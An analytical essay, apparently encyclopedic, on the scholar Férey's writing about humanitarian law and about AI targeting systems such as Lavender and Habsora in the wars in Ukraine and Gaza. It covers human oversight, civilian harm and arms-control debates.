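Férey had moved to IRSEM by the time she published "Le droit international humanitaire à l'heure des prédateurs" ("International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Predators") on 8 September 2026. The article appeared in an issue of Politique étrangère on how new technologies and shifts of power are changing war (*On (New) War*, 2026). In the summary on the French contents page (*De la (nouvelle) guerre*, 2026), she gives national courts the task of completing what international law has begun. States have written the international conventions into their domestic law, which has led to new criminal offences, specially trained judges and mechanisms of cooperation.

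The 2022 study had portrayed national courts less favourably. From 1998, American judges accepted increasingly weak links to the United States as grounds for prosecution. A payment in dollars or an email passing through an American server could be enough. Férey also warned against overestimating Israel's Supreme Court as a check on the army. Military lawyers gave a first opinion, which the judges approved in most cases. When the judges disagreed, the two sides worked out a second opinion together.

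She also described Israel's committees of inquiry as a "legal shield". The International Criminal Court leaves a case to national authorities if they are already dealing with it, so a domestic investigation can protect suspects from international prosecution as well as lead to their punishment at home. The court may still act when a state is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely.

The two positions are compatible, because if law is an instrument of power, prosecutors and victims can use it too. In 2022 she had already cited Philip Alston, a United Nations special rapporteur, who preferred ordinary national courts to committees of inquiry because courts can impose penalties. But the positions differ in emphasis. In 2022 she advised a defence ministry on using norms to preserve or even increase its freedom of action, whereas a court that enforces humanitarian law will sometimes reduce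 that freedom, including for French forces.

Her earlier work also points to the main difficulty with relying on national courts. In 2022 she observed that litigation constrains governments mainly in liberal democracies, where judges are independent. She also observed that universal jurisdiction, which lets a country's courts try grave crimes committed elsewhere, had lost much of its reach. Even if a foreign court convicts a commander from a country without independent judges, some state still has to arrest him.

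## Artificial intelligence in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, 2024 to 2026

Technology was a side issue in Férey's book on targeted killing, where she treated the drone as one weapon among several. It became her main subject in autumn 2024 in *From Ukraine to Gaza*, an article she wrote with Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde for Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère*. They argue that artificial intelligence speeds up military operations until people have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and that states urgently need to regulate it. De Roucy-Rochegonde, who runs Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, published her own book on AI in war that October.

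Software speeds up targeting by sorting data from drones, satellites and phones, which collect far more than analysts can look at. By 2009, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded so much footage that the CIA expected to need 24 years to watch it. Software can pick out a vehicle by its radar signature, or a person by a "pattern of life", meaning recurring habits. It then passes the result to an officer as a possible target. The officer gets more proposals than before and has less time for each.

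### Ukraine, the weaker side

Ukraine uses AI to make up for having fewer soldiers and weapons than Russia. Before the 2022 invasion, Russia was reputed to be a leader in military AI, but Ukraine's army has made more striking use of it. Much of this use is a response to jamming, which can cut the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs. A drone with AI on board can continue its mission after losing contact with its operator. Because the operator then no longer controls the last part of the attack, even an army that only wants its drones to survive jamming has a reason to move towards autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

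Ukrainian forces also use neural networks to find Russian units by combining ground photographs, drone video and satellite images. One system, Skykit, is a mobile intelligence centre based on software from the American company Palantir. It analyses satellite images and draws up strike plans that a unit can carry out without contacting the chain of command.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, offered the company's services to Ukraine free of charge in June 2022, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Starlink followed. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde see self-interest in this aid. The companies gained combat data they could not get elsewhere, and Palantir and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI also repaired reputations damaged by suspicions of mass surveillance. By June 2024, "Tested in Ukraine" had become a selling point at the Eurosatory arms fair. Ukraine's advantage may be temporary,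 since the companies can sell what they learned there to much stronger armies.

### Gaza, the stronger side

Israel had invested in military AI for years and used it to strengthen an advantage it already had. The army called its May 2021 operation in Gaza the "first AI war", and during that operation it used a swarm of small drones to find and target members of Hamas. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it relied on AI targeting systems, software that processes surveillance data to propose targets. Most of what the public knows about three of these systems comes from two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call:

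- Habsora ("the Gospel") proposes buildings that an armed group may be using. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, +972 reported that it generates targets "almost automatically".
- Lavender estimates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, by comparing that person's communications with those of known members. It marked about 37,000 people.
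- Where's Daddy? follows the people Lavender has marked and alerts officers when they come home, often to their families.

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024. He spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had personally used AI to generate targets, according to the American news site Common Dreams. In his article *Lavender*, Abraham also identified the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 as "Brigadier General Y.S.", who wrote a 2021 book on cooperation between humans and machines.

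The army disputes part of this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny in its statement that Lavender exists. Both sides agree that a person is involved between the listing of a target and the strike, but they disagree about how much that person does.

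### Three errors

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde find at least three errors in Israel's use of these systems.

The data were unreliable. Lavender treated frequent changes of phone as a sign of membership, but human rights activists and journalists also change phones often, as do displaced people who use whatever phone they can find to call their families. The sign must have become less useful as the war went on, because every bombardment that drove people from their homes led more innocent people to change phones often.

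Overconfident and under pressure to hit back hard after 7 October, officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking a person Lavender had proposed, even though the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Both figures come from the +972 and Local Call report. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing their normal practice. Local Call's editor, Meron Rapoport, spoke more cautiously of 20 seconds "in some cases". The figure is therefore good evidence that such short checks took place, but not an average for the whole army.

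If Lavender marks 1,000 people, about 100 of them are wrong at that error rate, and one officer who spends 20 seconds on each name gets through the list in five hours and 33 minutes. Even more worrying than the short time, the officer checked only that the target was a man. That would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or belonged to the same WhatsApp group, and Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde report both kinds of mistake. Most of the 100 would probably stay on the list. Checking a target's sex falls far short of the well-verified information about identity and activities that Israel's Supreme Court had required in 2006.

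Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde consider the Israeli army's targeting doctrine at the very least suspect under international law, above all under the rule of proportionality, because it accepted many civilian deaths around a target. In their view, AI made this permissive doctrine look rational. Better software would not solve the problem, because even if Lavender never misidentified anyone, the army would still have to decide how many civilians it was prepared to kill along with a junior fighter.

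### The human in the loop

Armies often respond to such worries by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each use of force a system proposes. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde conclude from both wars that this does not guarantee meaningful control. The person may have too little time to assess a proposal. AI systems also sometimes produce results that even their programmers cannot explain, and an operator may know that a recommendation is based on tapped phone calls but not what the callers said. Operators then tend to trust the machine more than the evidence warrants, which is known as automation bias.

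They connect this with the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1956, with nuclear weapons in mind, of a "Promethean gap" between what people can do with technology and their limited ability to grasp it and feel responsible for it. With Lavender, the officer who approves a name doesn't see the reasoning that produced it and usually doesn't see the person who dies.

Their conclusion about human control is convincing, but automation bias may not be the main reason for it in Gaza. Rapoport said that soldiers felt they had to approve the machine's choices, which could mean that they trusted it too much or that they were following orders. According to Abraham's report, the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer whose superiors want the list approved quickly needs different orders, and training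 against automation bias would do little to help.

### Regulation

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde call for arms control partly because of the precedents these wars set. Ukraine and Israel both describe their wars as a fight for survival, which makes it easier to set ethical doubts aside, and other states or armed groups may follow their example. An enemy could also corrupt the data an AI system relies on, and a system that keeps learning during a mission could begin to behave in ways nobody intended.

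They trace the international debate from the Stop Killer Robots coalition of 2012 to the 2016 decision to set up a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the convention's member states asked the group to formulate elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling in advance whether it would be legally binding.

Rules on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because it only proposes people to target, and an officer approves the attack. The day after Abraham's report, Fortune (2024) noted that most warnings about AI in war had focused on "Terminator-style" weapons. To address what Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde describe in Gaza, states would also need rules on how people verify a target, including what evidence they must see before approving it.

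### The case for precision

Supporters of military AI argue that it can spare civilians, because people under fire are tired, frightened and prone to error, and better technology could make targeting more precise and more lawful. Harper (2025), who directs research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, describes this argument and the reply that AI may decide as badly as people or worse. She thinks both sides overlook that machines may be unable to reproduce every part of human decision-making, and that people may not want them to.

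Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue from the record of the two wars that AI has not produced a "cleaner" war. They say armies have used force much faster and on a much wider scale, because the technology lets them target more people at lower cost and with an appearance of rational justification. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI by itself makes war more humane. It is weaker against the claim that AI could do so under strict rules, because the Israeli army loosened its rules while using the software. The argument also relies mostly on evidence from Gaza. For Ukraine, the article describes what the systems can do but gives no error rates or figures for civilian harm.

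### "Iron Swords"

A year later, Férey examined the Israeli campaign in much more detail. Férey and Néron-Bancel (2025), in *Iron Swords*, study its first year as a military "lessons learned" exercise and leave aside whether it was legitimate. Pierre Néron-Bancel is a French army officer who was then a military fellow at Ifri. They use figures from +972 to compare the pace of Israel's operations in Gaza:

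| Operation | Days counted | Targets | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead (2008–2009) | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense (2012) | 8 | 1,500 | 187 |
| Protective Edge (2014) | 51 | 5,748 | 112 |
| Guardian of the Walls (2021) | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| Swords of Iron (2023) | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2021, in what the army called its first AI war, it struck fewer targets per day than in 2012. AI alone did not raise the pace, so something else must have changed by October 2023.

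Férey and Néron-Bancel attribute much of this to Israel's targeting policy. On 9 October 2023 the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Nearly half of the 15,000 targets were "power targets", such as residential towers, universities and government offices. According to the study, the army struck them to make the population suffer enough to turn against Hamas. In 2021 the army had taken care to evacuate such buildings first, but in 2023 it did not do so systematically. It dropped millions of leaflets and sent warnings to phones, but it largely gave up "roof knocking", the practice of firing a light warning shot at a roof a few minutes before the real strike.

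The army also extended its targeted killings in Gaza, which had mostly been aimed at senior commanders, to every member of Hamas, however junior. Férey and Néron-Bancel compare Lavender's method to American "signature strikes", because the army could select a man by his behaviour without formally confirming his identity. Officers told Abraham that the army usually used unguided bombs on low-ranking men, to save its guidance kits.

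The Israeli air force reported striking 1,200 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign, and later in the war its aircraft could support ground troops within about 12 minutes. By September 2024 the fighting had damaged or destroyed 63 percent of the urban infrastructure in the Gaza Strip and left more than 47 million tons of debris, compared with 2 million in 2014.

The study's estimate of deaths from Lavender's errors is much less reliable. Férey and Néron-Bancel take 10 percent of 37,000 names to get 3,700 people whom the army may have targeted by mistake. They assume that each was at home with five others and arrive at about 18,500 dead civilians, which they consider close to the total death toll after 35 days. They cite no source for that toll. Their calculation also assumes that the army struck everyone on the list, which it cannot have done in that time, since it struck only 15,000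 targets of all kinds. On the same assumptions, strikes on the 33,300 people whom Lavender had identified correctly would have killed another 166,500 people around them, whereas Common Dreams reported a total Palestinian death toll of at least 32,975 in early April 2024. The 10 percent error rate is alarming in itself, but the estimate is not a usable count of the dead.

Férey and Néron-Bancel are more careful with the Israeli army's numbers. By March 2024 the army claimed to have killed 13,000 Hamas fighters, while Hamas acknowledged losing 6,000. The army's brigade commanders reported its figures, and nobody checked them systematically.

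The study also gives a prewar example of misplaced trust in software. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise matched a Hamas attack plan that Israel already had. Her superiors dismissed such warnings as unrealistic, and the central information system's algorithms blocked her report. Yossi Sariel, the general who had set up that system, also wrote the 2021 book on humans and machines. More data would not have helped, because Israel already had the warning and failed to act on it.

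The army estimated that it had dismantled 22 of Hamas's 24 battalions after a year. Férey and Néron-Bancel accept that this was a tactical success but describe the accompanying destruction as massive and deliberate. Hamas still held hostages and remained a political force, while the harm to civilians had damaged Israel's standing abroad.

### The MSF debate and the war with Iran

On 14 October 2025, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde discussed these subjects at Médecins sans frontières, with Fabrice Weissman as moderator. In their published introduction, the organisers argued that armies had long presented AI and drones as ways to limit casualties, and that Gaza and Ukraine revealed a more disturbing reality. They mentioned surveillance systems that give each Palestinian a "risk score". The introduction is close to the argument of the 2024 article, but it does not record what Férey said.

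AI targeting played a large part in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on a system called Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, but that finding alone does not show whether software proposed the school as a target. Férey is not known to have commented publicly on the use of AI in this war.

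### Had her view of technology changed?

In 2020 Férey argued that the practice of targeted killing was new, not the weapon. The 2024 article ends with two opposing views of military technology. In the first, technology is neutral, and it makes no moral difference whether a mine or a swarm of drones destroys a tank. In the second, technology is "performative", meaning that new tools change the missions an army gives its troops. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde clearly favour the second view, which seems hard to reconcile with Férey's 2020 argument.

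The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lavender helps decide who will die, while a drone delivers the bomb. Choosing an individual is the core of targeted killing, the practice Férey had studied. She could hold that it matters little whether a commando or a drone kills a man, but a great deal whether analysts or software put him on the list. Scale and speed are then largely a separate issue from the point she made in 2020.

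Even so, Férey now gives technology more weight as a cause. Some of this change may come from her co-author. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) recalls Hannah Arendt's 1970 warning that a robot army, which would let one man destroy anyone at the press of a button, might upset the primacy of power over violence. That is a larger claim about the effects of technology than any in Férey's book.

"Iron Swords" suggests how her two positions are compatible. Férey and Néron-Bancel write that killing every member of Hamas was unrealistic only a few years before the war, but that data and computing power made it feasible. Yet Israel already had targeting software in 2021 and still evacuated towers before bombing them. The software made a much larger campaign of killing possible, and after 7 October the government and the army chose to carry it out.
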